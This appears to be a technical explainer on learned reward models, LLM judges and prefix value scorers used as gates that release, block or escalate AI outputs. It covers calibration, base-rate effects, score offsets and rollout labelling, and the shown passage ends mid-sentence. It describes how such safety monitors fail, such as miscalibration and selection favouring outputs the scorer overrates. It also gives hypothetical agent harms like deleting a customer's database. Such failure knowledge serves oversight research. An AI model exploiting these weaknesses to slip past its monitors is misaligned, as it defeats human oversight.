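# Learned reward and evaluation models as output gates: calibration and reliability

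## How a learned output gate works

An output gate is a rule that determines what happens to an AI system's output. The output may be unfinished, such as half of a chatbot's reply or the first twenty steps of a coding agent's bug fix. A second model scores the output, and the gate uses that score to release the output, withhold it, make the system try again, or pass the case to a stronger model or a person.

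Developers train a model to predict an output's grade because the check they trust is usually unavailable when the decision is due. A test suite can grade a patch only once the patch exists, and an expert can grade a sample of answers but not every answer a product gives in a day. The *generator* is the model or agent whose outputs the gate checks, and the *prefix* is the prompt and everything generated so far. The *eventual score* is the grade the finished output would get from the trusted standard, and the *scorer* is the learned model that predicts it. Higher scores stand for better outputs, so risk is one minus the score. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, call learned scorers proxies because, unlike a program that checks an answer, they are only as valid as their training and the way a system uses them.

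### One run through a gate

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a simple gate in *StopLoss*. The generator is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, working as a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems. The trusted standard is the benchmark's verifier, which passes or fails the finished work.

The agent reads files, edits code and runs commands. The gate first checks the run after the agent's fifth tool step, and then every three steps. At each check, five trained copies of a small language model receive the step count and the last three actions with their results. The copies generate no text, and the gate uses only the probabilities they assign to three possible answers, CONTINUE, DELIVER and ABORT. It takes ABORT's share, averaged over the five copies, as the risk of failure. If that risk reaches the threshold, the gate ends the run. Otherwise the agent continues to the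 next check. Liang and colleagues set the threshold beforehand on 90 successful runs, aiming to stop no more than 5% of them.

A gate can make two kinds of error. A *false block* stops an acceptable output, and a *false release* lets an unacceptable one through. On Verified, the gate stopped about three of the 306 test runs that would have passed and only about six of the 119 that would have failed. Its checks cost 44 cents in total, and it still lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5%. On SWE-bench Pro, a costlier benchmark, the same threshold stopped 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded, but the cost per solved task still fell by 24.2%. Whether that saving justifies losing 40 solutions depends on how much they were needed.

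### Before, during and after generation

A gate on finished outputs can evaluate the complete answer. It can keep a bad answer from the user if the system holds the text back until the check is over, but it cannot recover the computation used to generate that answer. If a chat product displays words as the model produces them, it must either delay the whole reply or show text that the gate may later reject, as *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes.

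At the other extreme, a gate can act on the prompt alone. This saves all the computation a bad answer would use, but it is often hard to predict from the prompt which line of reasoning the generator will take or where it will go wrong.

A gate that checks during generation can stop the rest of the text or an agent's next command, but it cannot undo what the user has already seen. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a report on a guard model for streamed replies, identifies two possible mistakes. The guard may fire on a prefix that would have stayed safe, or it may fire only after the user has seen the harmful part. Waiting for more text makes the first mistake less likely but the second more likely, because a reply that opens with what one would need to synthesise a compound can still turn into a refusal, a textbook overview or a recipe.

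A gate that reads the output as it is generated can be much better at picking out correct answers, though. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested gates on Phi-3, a small language model that solves only 16% of the competition problems in the OlympiadBench benchmark. They let each gate withhold 90% of the answers. Of the remaining answers, 64% were correct with a gate that checked at every token (a word or piece of a word), compared with 34% for the best gate that saw only the prompt and 33% for the best gate that checked once, at token 100.

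### What a prefix is worth

A scorer of finished outputs estimates a grade that is already settled. A scorer of prefixes has to estimate something that depends on the future, and the *value function* makes that precise:

V(x, y_1:t) = E[ r(x, y) | x, y_1:t ]

Here x is the prompt, y_1:t is the first t tokens of the output, and r(x, y) is the score of the finished output y. V is the average of this score over all the ways a stated generator might finish the output, weighted by their probability. When the score is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, V is the probability that the output will turn out correct. *Process reward models*, which score a reasoning trace after each step, fit the same definition. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats their score as the chance of a correct final answer given the steps so far. For safety, Kavumba and colleagues use the expected harmfulness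 of likely continuations. To estimate it for a prefix, they sample 16 *rollouts*, or complete continuations, from four different models and average a safety judge's scores.

A prefix's value depends on the generator that will complete it, because a strong model may rescue an opening that a weak one would botch. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) treats this dependence as a defect. It proves that, even with unlimited training, a value function of this kind may score a prefix that could lead to the best possible answer below another prefix, because the base model tends to continue the promising one badly. This objection is fair when the goal is to steer a search toward the best answer, but it is weaker for a gate, because the current generator will finish the output. However, the values the scorer should predict change whenever the developer replaces the generator.

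Values of successive prefixes obey a simple law. Suppose a model is solving a word problem and is about to pick a method. With probability 0.6 it sets up an equation, and from there it gets the right answer 90% of the time. With probability 0.4 it starts trying out numbers, and from there it succeeds 30% of the time. Before the choice, the value is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66

One step later the value will be either 0.9 or 0.3, and the average of those two, weighted by their probabilities, is again 0.66. A process whose current value equals the weighted average of its possible next values is called a *martingale*. The property holds beyond this example because averaging over all endings at once gives the same result as averaging within each branch and then across the branches. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues,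 2026) builds this one-step average for language models token by token, counting "the output ends here" as one more branch. *Training-free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons* (2024) proves the same property in one line for diffusion models, which generate by removing noise in stages.

The scores from an exact value function form a martingale, meaning that at each step the expected next score equals the current one. If a scorer's average score across everything the generator produces reliably falls as outputs are generated, the scorer is too generous early or too harsh late. Statisticians also use martingales to limit how often a gate that checks repeatedly blocks acceptable outputs.

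Davidov and colleagues derive the natural rule for a gate, which is to stop when the value falls below that of the fallback. In the example, if the fallback is a human expert and the developer values handing over a problem at 0.5, the gate lets the equation branch run and hands over the other one. The average is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, against 0.66 without a gate. If the gate checked only before the choice of branch, the value would be 0.66, which is above 0.5, so the gate would let everything run and gain nothing. Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule never does worse on average than running every output to the end, as long as the value function is exact.

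Even with perfect values, the gate makes mistakes. It stops 40 of every 100 outputs, and 12 of those 40 would have been right. Since 66 of the 100 would have been right, the gate blocks nearly a fifth of the good outputs. A scorer that sees only the prefix cannot avoid this, because the information that would separate those 12 from the other 28 does not exist yet.

### Ranking, estimating and deciding

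Developers use scores in three ways, each with different requirements. Ranking requires the least. A system that samples ten answers and returns the highest-scoring one needs only their order, so halving every score would not change the result. Ranking depends on *discrimination*, which is how well the scores place good outputs above bad ones. The usual measure is AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen good output scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

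Reading a score as a probability also requires *calibration*. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* gives medical statisticians' plain description of it: among patients with a predicted 30% chance of an event, 30% go on to have the event. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery, points out that a model can rank patients perfectly and still overestimate every risk, in which case any decision that depends on the absolute risk goes wrong.

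Whether calibration matters for the release decision depends on how the developer states the threshold. A rule like "withhold the lowest-scoring tenth" uses only the order of the scores. Davidov and colleagues confirmed that stretching or squeezing the scores doesn't change the accuracy of the answers released under such a rule, as long as the order stays the same. But if the rule is "withhold anything with less than a 50% chance of being correct", an uncalibrated scorer will set the cutoff at some other probability.

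A model can distinguish correct from incorrect answers well and still be poorly calibrated. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a large model to estimate the probability that a smaller model's answers to hard mathematics problems were correct. The estimates had a good AUC, 0.89, but averaged 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct. Despite this overestimate, a cutoff of 0.5 identified just 65% of the correct answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested a standard *reward model*, a scorer trained on judgements of which of two outputs is better. Its raw score, converted to the range from 0 to 1, averaged 0.90 on answers of which 47% were correct.

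Pooling data can hide miscalibration. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a detector of AI alignment failures on 31 benchmarks and found a median AUC of 0.905. The detector's probabilities looked nearly calibrated when all the benchmarks were pooled. Within individual benchmarks, however, its average probability differed from the true failure rate by a median of 0.125, so much of the pooled calibration apparently came from errors cancelling out. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models with higher benchmark accuracy tend to be better calibrated. The correlation is strong but imperfect, so a developer who needs probabilities still has to check their calibration directly.

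### Why most blocks can be wrong

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) stress in *E-valuator* that calibration does not determine how many good outputs a gate will stop. A low false-block rate does not mean that most blocks are correct, because that also depends on the *base rate*, the share of outputs that are unacceptable before gating.

Take 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are unacceptable. The gate catches 95 of the 100 and falsely blocks 0.5% of the rest.

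| | Blocked | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Acceptable | about 500 | about 99,400 | 99,900 |
| Total | about 595 | about 99,405 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of roughly 595 blocks are correct, or about 16%. With the same gate, that share rises as bad outputs become more common. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to detectors of AI-written essays. If a detector flags 95% of AI essays and 5% of human ones, and one essay in a hundred comes from AI, 16% of its flags are correct. A larger proportion of AI essays can raise that to 95% without any change to the detector.

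*Odds Law* (2026) shows that passing a gate multiplies the odds that an output is good by the pass rate of good outputs divided by the pass rate of bad ones. In the example, that is 0.995 / 0.05, or about 20. The gate therefore reduces the share of unacceptable outputs from one in 1,000 before the gate to about one in 20,000 among those released. It works well in this respect even though five of every six blocks are mistakes. Few people will mind those mistakes if a block only sends the output to a second model, but they will if it cuts off a paying customer.

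MagicSchool, which sells AI tools to schools, had this problem. Its evaluators are language models that flag bad responses for staff to review later rather than blocking them, but the same arithmetic applies. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) report in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that 24 of 4,002 flags (0.6%) were real failures. They then narrowed the grading instructions, picked a judge model for each kind of failure and, for most kinds, raised a flag only when several runs of the judge all agreed. After that, 43 of 88 flags were real failures. The new evaluators also caught all 570 test cases of severe failure, but those cases were synthetic and deliberately blatant, so they don't show how many subtle failures the stricter evaluators now miss.

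Test sets with a high share of bad examples make a gate's blocks look far more reliable than they will be in use. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can foresee another model's unethical actions, corrects for this by computing precision (the share of flags that are right) as if only 8% of cases were bad. That 8% is the rate of malicious user queries, the nearest available stand-in for the rate of model misbehaviour.

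### How gates fail

- **Wrong target:** the scorer may learn to predict something other than the eventual score, as when Lenin and colleagues gave their first guard pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, and found that it judged the prompt instead of the reply and handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly.
- **Training error:** even with the right target, limited data or a flawed training method can leave the scorer's estimates far from the true value function.
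- **Miscalibration:** the scores may rank outputs well while their numbers are too high or too low, so that a threshold stated as a probability cuts in the wrong place.
- **Repeated checks:** every extra check gives a good output another chance to dip below the threshold, and one dip is enough to block it.
- **Selection:** when a system samples many outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one, it favours outputs that the scorer overrates.
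- **Shift:** a threshold that suits one set of tasks can fail on another, as when Liang and colleagues aimed to lose at most 5% of good runs and lost 28% on SWE-bench Pro.

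## What the number from a reward model or a judge means

A gate with one threshold needs scores that mean the same thing for every prompt. Standard reward model training doesn't guarantee this, because the model learns only which of two answers to the same prompt is better.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Labellers see a prompt x with two answers, A and B, and pick the one they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, turns the two scores into the probability of that choice:

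P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Training makes the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

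where y_w is the answer the labeller chose and y_l the one the labeller rejected. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on differences between rewards.

Now take a second reward model whose scores differ from the first model's by a constant that depends only on the prompt, so that r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For any two answers to the same prompt,

r'(x, A) − r'(x, B) = [r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

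The constant cancels, so each choice has the same probability under both models, and their training loss is the same however many comparisons the developer collects. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, add that the two models rank the answers to each prompt identically. A benchmark that measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers therefore gives both models the same score.

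A gate can. Suppose one user asks for the capital of Australia and another asks for a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. Two reward models score a good and a bad answer to each:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" (right) | 5 | 1 |
| "Sydney" (wrong) | 2 | −2 |
| A valid proof | 1 | 1 |
| A circular proof | −2 | −2 |

Both models score the good answer 3 points above the bad one on both prompts, so their losses are equal. With Model 2, a threshold of 0 releases the good answers and blocks the bad ones. With Model 1, a threshold of 1.5 releases "Sydney" and blocks the valid proof, and any threshold low enough to release the proof also releases "Sydney".

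Applying the sigmoid to a single score gives the probability that a labeller would prefer the answer to an imaginary one with a score of exactly 0, but the training data don't determine how good that imaginary answer is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a single Bradley-Terry score has no probabilistic meaning on its own and that safety gating needs an extra calibration layer. Such a layer can correct the scores on average, but if it uses only the raw score and preserves the order, it will still rate "Sydney" above the valid proof.

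### What the offsets look like in real models

The proof allows the offsets c(x) to take any value, but a real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so its offsets may follow some pattern. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether that pattern is useful. They took 378 prompts with four answers each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and scored all the answers with six reward models. Each model's top-scoring 30% of answers across all prompts had an average rating between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random choice.

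They then subtracted from each score the average that the same model gave to twelve other answers to that prompt. This removes much of the prompt's offset without changing the order of the answers to that prompt. The average rating of the kept answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest drop came from a model trained only on comparisons, so its offsets contained information about which prompts had good answers, even though its loss did not require it to learn this.

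The offsets can also be much too large. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, differences between prompts explained 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores but almost none of the variation in the human ratings. A raw threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of the first dataset kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2 for five of the six models.

Some of that jump may reflect real differences between the two datasets, which have different raters and sources of answers. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski instead set the threshold by the estimated risk of a low rating, the share of poor answers among those kept stayed within five percentage points for four of the six models. Raw reward scores are therefore often usable across prompts, but a developer has to check this for each new set of prompts.

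### Letting labellers reject everything

One repair changes the question that labellers answer. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add an "outside option" with which a labeller can reject every candidate. They treat rejection as one more candidate and set its score to 0 for every prompt. The probability of choosing answer i then becomes

P(i | x) = e^R(x, y_i) / (1 + Σ_j e^R(x, y_j))

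The 1 in the denominator is the rejection option, since e^0 = 1. Adding a positive constant to every answer's score now changes the loss, because the model predicts fewer rejections than the labellers made. The score R is the log-odds that a labeller chooses the answer over rejection, so a positive score means that acceptance is more likely than rejection. The standard for acceptance can still vary by prompt. Labellers may reject a factual answer for a small error that they would forgive in a story, so a score of zero can correspond to different levels of quality on different prompts.

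The zero point depends on how often people reject answers, so developers should not balance the data by resampling it. Suppose labellers see two answers at a time and reject both in 10% of cases. If a developer resamples the data until rejections make up half of it, every score drops by about 2.2, by Rho and Lee's formula. An answer that would beat rejection nine times out of ten then scores 0, which implies it would do so only half the time.

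Rho and Lee tested the method on film reviews. A small language model continued the openings of reviews, and a sentiment classifier stood in for the labellers, scoring each continuation from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The researchers added random noise and recorded whether the first continuation, the second, or rejection (scored 0) ranked highest. They trained the reward model on 10,000 such choices.

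Even with a proper zero, the gate made many mistakes when it picked the best of several samples. False releases rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad review that the scorer overrates. At 32 samples, the gate released 54% of the unacceptable reviews it judged. Rho and Lee then raised the threshold with the number of samples, to 0.60 after the first 16 and 0.75 after all 32. That cut false releases to 63, but it raised false blocks from 74 to 548 and lowered the share of acceptable reviews that passed from 95.4% to 65.7%.

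The experiment leaves the central idea largely untested. The simulated labellers used the same cutoff, neutral sentiment, for every prompt, so the model never had to learn one that varied between prompts. The noise was also heavy enough that a perfectly positive review would be chosen over rejection only 73% of the time. Even with human labellers, R measures how likely people are to accept an answer, which can differ from how likely the answer is to be correct.

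### A fixed zero, and the data behind it

*ZeroPoint* (Marín, 2026) studies the same gap in a simpler kind of system, one that reads a text and picks an option from a list, such as the queue for a customer's support ticket. Sometimes no option fits. A model trained only to pick the best option cannot indicate this, because its probabilities must add up to 1 across the listed options. Three equally useless options get a third each, just as three equally good ones would.

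ZeroPoint gives each option a non-negative "depth" a, and gives the empty answer ("none of these") a fixed depth of zero. The probability of an option is proportional to e^(a/T) − 1, and that of the empty answer to e^b, where T and b are learned and the same for every input. An option with zero depth has zero weight, so adding irrelevant options to the list doesn't lower the probability of the empty answer. For any input, the released model picks only an option whose depth exceeds about 1.17.

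How much of the benefit comes from this design? Marín froze the text encoder, trained several different output layers on it, and compared them on 7,537 cases:

| Output layer | Correct decisions | AUC for "does any option fit?" | Picked an option with at least 90% confidence when none fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed zero | 69.7% | 0.861 | 5.2% |
| Learned "none" class | 69.6% | 0.859 | 3.9% |
| Ordinary probabilities with a threshold | 61.3% | 0.711 | 28.9% |

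Unlike the last layer, the first two were trained on lists that lacked the right option. Those examples account for most of the improvement, and the exact form of the zero makes little difference. This makes sense because the decision needs only the gap between each option and "none", which a model learns when it learns its own "none" class.

The fixed zero helped more in an earlier prototype. For ticket queues that had never been missing during training, its AUC was 0.672, while the learned class was no better than chance at 0.472. So the design may matter most where examples of failure are lacking. But it doesn't solve difficult cases. When Marín removed a ticket's own queue and left similar ones on the list, the released model confidently chose a wrong queue 18.7% of the time.

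### Training on absolute labels

Developers can also ask labellers whether each output is acceptable, instead of asking them to compare outputs. A classifier trained on the answers outputs a probability p, and its loss is −log p when the output is acceptable and −log(1 − p) when it isn't. If 70% of similar outputs are acceptable, the average loss is lowest at p = 0.7. A prompt-dependent offset would move p away from that value and raise the loss, so training discourages such an offset.

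Numerical ratings also constrain the offset, the constant that could be added to every score for a prompt without changing the differences between them. For a group of answers to one prompt, the squared error of the scores splits into two parts. The first measures errors in the differences between answers. The second is the squared gap between the group's average score and its average rating, and only this part constrains the offset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched models with and without this second part, on four rated answers to each of 5,239 prompts. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, including it raised the average rating of the top-scoring 30% of answers by 0.118 points. There was no such gain when the model was given average ratings from other prompts.

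The model trained without the averages nevertheless picked the better of two answers to the same prompt slightly more often (76.1% against 75.3%). A developer who chose between the two models using an ordinary reward-model benchmark would have picked the one that works less well as a gate.

Absolute labels also have a weakness, because people's standards change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad, which is an outside option in everyday use. For pairs of models that had not changed, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% between May 2023 and August 2024 and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose even among votes from the same network address, so a change of voters can't be the whole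 explanation. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend.

So comparisons stayed valid while the zero point of the scale shifted. A classifier trained on 2023 labels would apply 2023 standards. Chen and colleagues found that most of the drift was common to all models. Estimating this shared drift from other models' votes and subtracting it cut the average trend for a given model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer could use the same method by asking labellers to grade a fixed set of old outputs alongside the new ones.

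### Asking a judge for a probability

A judge is a general-purpose language model that a developer prompts to grade outputs. The developer can define the scale in the prompt or ask for a probability, but the judge's numbers may not match that definition, so the prompt may not solve the problem of the missing zero.

In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) wrote a plain-English prompt that comes close to asking for the value function. The judge is given four unfinished attempts at the same problem and the numbers of tokens used and left. For each attempt, it estimates the probability of a correct final answer if the attempt continues, on a scale where 1 means almost no chance, 5 about 50% and 10 almost certain. The researchers tell the judge to separate recoverable mistakes from fatal ones, and that "Incompleteness by itself is not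 a penalty."

These ratings worked well for ranking. The system dropped the lowest-rated quarter of the attempts every 2,048 tokens, for up to four rounds. With the open model GPT-OSS-20B as both generator and judge, this beat the best competing method by 10 percentage points on a set of coding problems. But the system used only the order of the ratings, so we can't tell from this result whether attempts rated 5 succeed about half the time, which we would need to know to set a threshold for a gate.

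The same judge can also rate the same answer very differently depending on which other answers it sees with it. One competition problem asked for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers. The right answer is 1/576, but many attempts assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1 and arrived at 576. Buvanesh and colleagues had the judge rate one of these wrong solutions 20 times on its own, and the ratings averaged 9.95 out of 10. When the judge rated the same solution in random groups of four, the average was 2.60. In one group, a correct solution gave 1/576, and the disagreement led the judge to identify the faulty assumption.

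A gate usually sees a single output, so it would get something like the 9.95. Asking again doesn't help when the judge makes the same mistake nearly every time. In Buvanesh and colleagues' experiments, repeated ratings averaged out the random errors, while the systematic ones levelled off. They estimate that with ever more ratings, systematic errors would account for 91% to 99% of the ranking error. A different judge can do better. When GPT-OSS-20B replaced the small model Qwen3.5-4B as the judge of Qwen's own answers, the share of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 17% to 7% on competition mathematics. Rating in groups also helps, but each score then depends on the other answers in the group, which partly restores the old problem. The judge also couldn't detect a mistake by comparing answers if all four made it.

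Judges that rate answers one at a time also have prompt offsets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 for absolute helpfulness ratings on HelpSteer2. Differences between prompts explained 46% of the variation in Sonnet's scores and 50% in Haiku's, about as much as for the reward models, but almost none of the variation in the human ratings.

Stated confidence also varies greatly between models of similar ability. In Marín's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each got about 60% of decisions right with "None of these" as an option. When no listed option fitted, Opus still chose one with at least 90% stated confidence in 0.9% of cases, and Sol did so in 26%. On tickets whose correct queue was missing from the options, the figures were 0.7% and 66%. A 90% confidence threshold that works for one judge could therefore be useless for another.

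### Reading an unfinished answer with a reward model for finished ones

Many developers already have a reward model for complete answers, and it will produce a number for any text, including half an answer. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a Bradley-Terry model trained only on complete answers may assign arbitrary scores to partial ones. As with the missing zero, the cause is the training loss. It contains no term for partial answers, so two models can give the same score to every complete answer and completely different scores to partial ones.

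Real models are less arbitrary than the theorem permits. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb et al., 2025) tested this on 50 prompts from a dataset about helpful and harmless replies. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the replies in blocks of 32 tokens, and a small reward model trained on human preferences scored the text after each block. The correlation between the partial score and the final score was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. Kendall's τ, which compares only the order of the scores, rose from 0.42 to 0.84.

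These figures look encouraging for a gate, but they don't show that the scores are accurate. The same reward model produced the partial and final scores, so a flaw in the model would affect both. The replies in the study's main experiments had at most 128 tokens, so the first three blocks contained at least three quarters of the text. The early figure matters more for a gate meant to stop bad replies with little computation, and a correlation of 0.51 means that the first block's score accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the final one. If the calculation pooled replies to different prompts, prompt offsets could also have raised the correlation, because the same offset enters both the partial and the final score.

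Even a perfect correlation wouldn't justify using the same threshold for prefixes and finished answers. Suppose three finished answers score 4, 2 and 0, and their prefixes score −1, −2 and −3. Each prefix score is half the final score, minus 3, so the correlation is exactly 1. But a gate that blocks scores below 1 would block one finished answer and all three prefixes. Shifting or stretching the scale doesn't change the correlation, but it does change which scores fall below the threshold. Quamar and colleagues avoid this problem because they use the scores only to choose the best of several candidate blocks at the same position. A gate would need either a scorer trained on prefixes from the start or a separate threshold for each position, set using prefixes whose final grades the developer knows.

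### "Bad so far" and "likely to end badly"

A score for a prefix can describe either the existing text or the result that will probably follow, and these often agree but not always. Suppose two coding agents are halfway through a bug fix. The first is renaming a function that appears in twelve files and has reached the sixth, so the program doesn't compile. If it continues, it will succeed nine times out of ten. The second has tidy code that passes every visible test, but it has misread the bug report and is repairing the wrong part of the program, so it will succeed only one time in five. A score for the existing code would favor the second agent, even though the first is more likely to succeed.

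A reward model that scores the work as it stands would rank the second agent higher. A value function gives the first agent 0.9 and the second 0.2, so a gate with a threshold of 0.5 would stop the second. If the purpose is to save computation on runs that will fail, the value function is the right score to use, and a gate based on the reward model would stop the wrong agent.

The score could also describe the best result still possible. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* proposes this for steering a search, giving each prefix the score of its best completion. A gate that used this score would let far too much through. The second agent could still reread the bug report and start again, so its best completion is as good as the first agent's, and the gate would let both continue.

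When the prefix already contains harm, however, that harm matters more than how the output is likely to end. A chatbot that shows its text as it writes might begin a reply with working instructions for a dangerous synthesis and end with a warning never to try it. The reader still has the instructions. Similarly, an agent might delete a customer's database and then complete its task perfectly. A grade based only on the final result could be high in both cases, so a gate meant to prevent such harm needs a score for what the generator has already done or is about to do, as well as a forecast of how the output will end.

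## Training a scorer of partial outputs on final results

A scorer learning to predict an output's final result needs example prefixes from outputs whose results the developer already knows. The easiest source is the generator's own past outputs, once the trusted standard has graded them.

### Copying the grade to every prefix

In the simplest method, the developer samples complete outputs from the generator and grades each one 1 for acceptable or 0 for unacceptable. Every prefix of an output gets that output's grade as its label. A wrong answer of 300 tokens yields about 300 examples labeled 0, including short prefixes that may contain no mistakes. The developer then trains the scorer to predict the label from the prefix, using cross-entropy loss, as for a classifier trained on absolute labels.

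Many of these labels look wrong individually, but they are right on average. Take the earlier word problem, in which the generator chooses between two methods and gets 66% of its answers right. In 100 sampled outputs, the prefix just before that choice appears 100 times, with about 66 labels of 1 and 34 of 0. If the scorer predicts p, the average loss at that prefix is

−0.66 log p − 0.34 log(1 − p)

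The slope of the loss is −0.66/p + 0.34/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = 0.66, the value of the prefix. By the same calculation, the best prediction is 0.9 once the generator has set up the equation and 0.3 once it has started on the numbers. In general, if a share V of the outputs that pass through a prefix are acceptable, the loss at that prefix is lowest at p = V, so the best predictor is the value function. Davidov and colleagues prove this for grades of 0 and 1 and, with squared error in place of cross-entropy, for grades on a continuous scale.

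*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) used this method at OpenAI. The team sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 school maths problems, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a GPT-3 model to predict the label after every token. A second version predicted it only at the end. The token-by-token version learned more slowly but eventually picked better solutions, while the single-prediction version soon overfitted. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that predicting throughout encourages a model to judge the reasoning instead of memorising correct answers.

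### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes enough data, and it is easy to overestimate how much there is. Ten thousand outputs of 500 tokens each contain five million labelled prefixes but only 10,000 independent grades, because all prefixes of an output share its grade. Long prefixes also almost never repeat, so the scorer has to generalise from similar ones.

The scorer must also be able to represent the value function. If it can't tell two kinds of prefix apart, its best prediction for both is their average label. Suppose half of a generator's outputs are right and 200 tokens long, and the other half are wrong and 400 tokens long. Two thirds of all prefixes are then labeled 0. A scorer that couldn't distinguish any of them would predict 1/3 everywhere, even at the first token, where the true value is 1/2. Davidov and colleagues cite evidence that wrong reasoning traces tend to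 be longer than correct ones, so a weak scorer's predictions may be too low early in an output.

Finally, the prefixes have to come from the generator in use, on the kind of prompts it will receive. Cobbe and colleagues trained their generator on a set of problems and then sampled its solutions to the same problems. A model usually does better on problems it has trained on, so a scorer trained on those solutions may overestimate success on new ones. This matters little for choosing the best of 100 solutions to one problem, but it could make a gate's threshold wrong.

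### A small probe on the generator's hidden states

The scorer can be a small network, or *probe*, instead of a second language model. At every token, the generator computes a *hidden state*, a list of typically several thousand numbers from which it predicts the next token. Davidov and colleagues train a two-layer probe to estimate the probability of success from this list. The probe adds about 10,000 parameters to a generator with billions.

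The hidden state at each position depends only on the prompt and the tokens so far, so the probe can't use information from later in the output. The generator computes these hidden states anyway, so running the probe at every token adds almost no computation.

But a probe can only use information that a small network can extract from the hidden state. It also needs access to the generator's internals, which providers of closed models generally don't give customers. Replacing the generator means training a new probe, because another model's hidden states encode information differently. The gate that Liang and colleagues built for coding agents avoids the access and retraining problems by taking the agent's actions as text input, but it requires running another language model.

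### Labels from people and from rollouts

A final grade copied to every step doesn't show where a solution went wrong. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), people marked individual steps of mathematical solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The labels describe whether a step is correct, not whether the solution will succeed. The researchers avoided solutions with obvious errors because labels on those are less useful, so the dataset isn't a random sample of what the generator writes.

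Labelling on this scale is expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labellers with rollouts. A second model, the "completer", finishes the solution eight times from each step, and a program checks the final answers. The step's *soft label* is the share of rollouts that reach the right answer. Its *hard label* is 1 if any rollout does and 0 otherwise.

Copying the final grade to a partial output is equivalent to computing a soft label from a single rollout, the generator's own. If the generator is also the completer, copying the grade and averaging over several rollouts have the same target, and the extra rollouts only reduce the noise. Math-Shepherd used a different model as the completer, so its labels measure how well that model could finish the work.

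Wang and colleagues tested the trained scorer by having it choose among 256 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. With solutions from the model LLaMA2-70B, it picked a correct answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for a scorer trained on whole solutions and 39.4% for a majority vote. With solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-67B, the figures were closer, at 47.0%, 45.3% and 45.4% respectively.

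Eight rollouts from each of ten steps come to 80 continuations, which take about as much computation as 40 complete outputs because they start partway through. The developer could instead sample those 40 outputs and copy their grades, which gives noisier labels but more varied prefixes. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the computation with a binary search for the first error. The search moves to the second half of a solution if any rollout from the middle succeeds, and to the first half otherwise. A 16-step solution then takes about 32 rollouts instead of 128. However, the search leaves most steps without a success rate, which a gate would need. Developers can also train a scorer on its own predictions for later prefixes, though this introduces other errors.

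### How noisy the labels are

*SCAN* (2025) treats noise, along with computing cost, as one of the two main problems with rollout labels. If the true probability of success is p, the share of successes in K rollouts has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/K)

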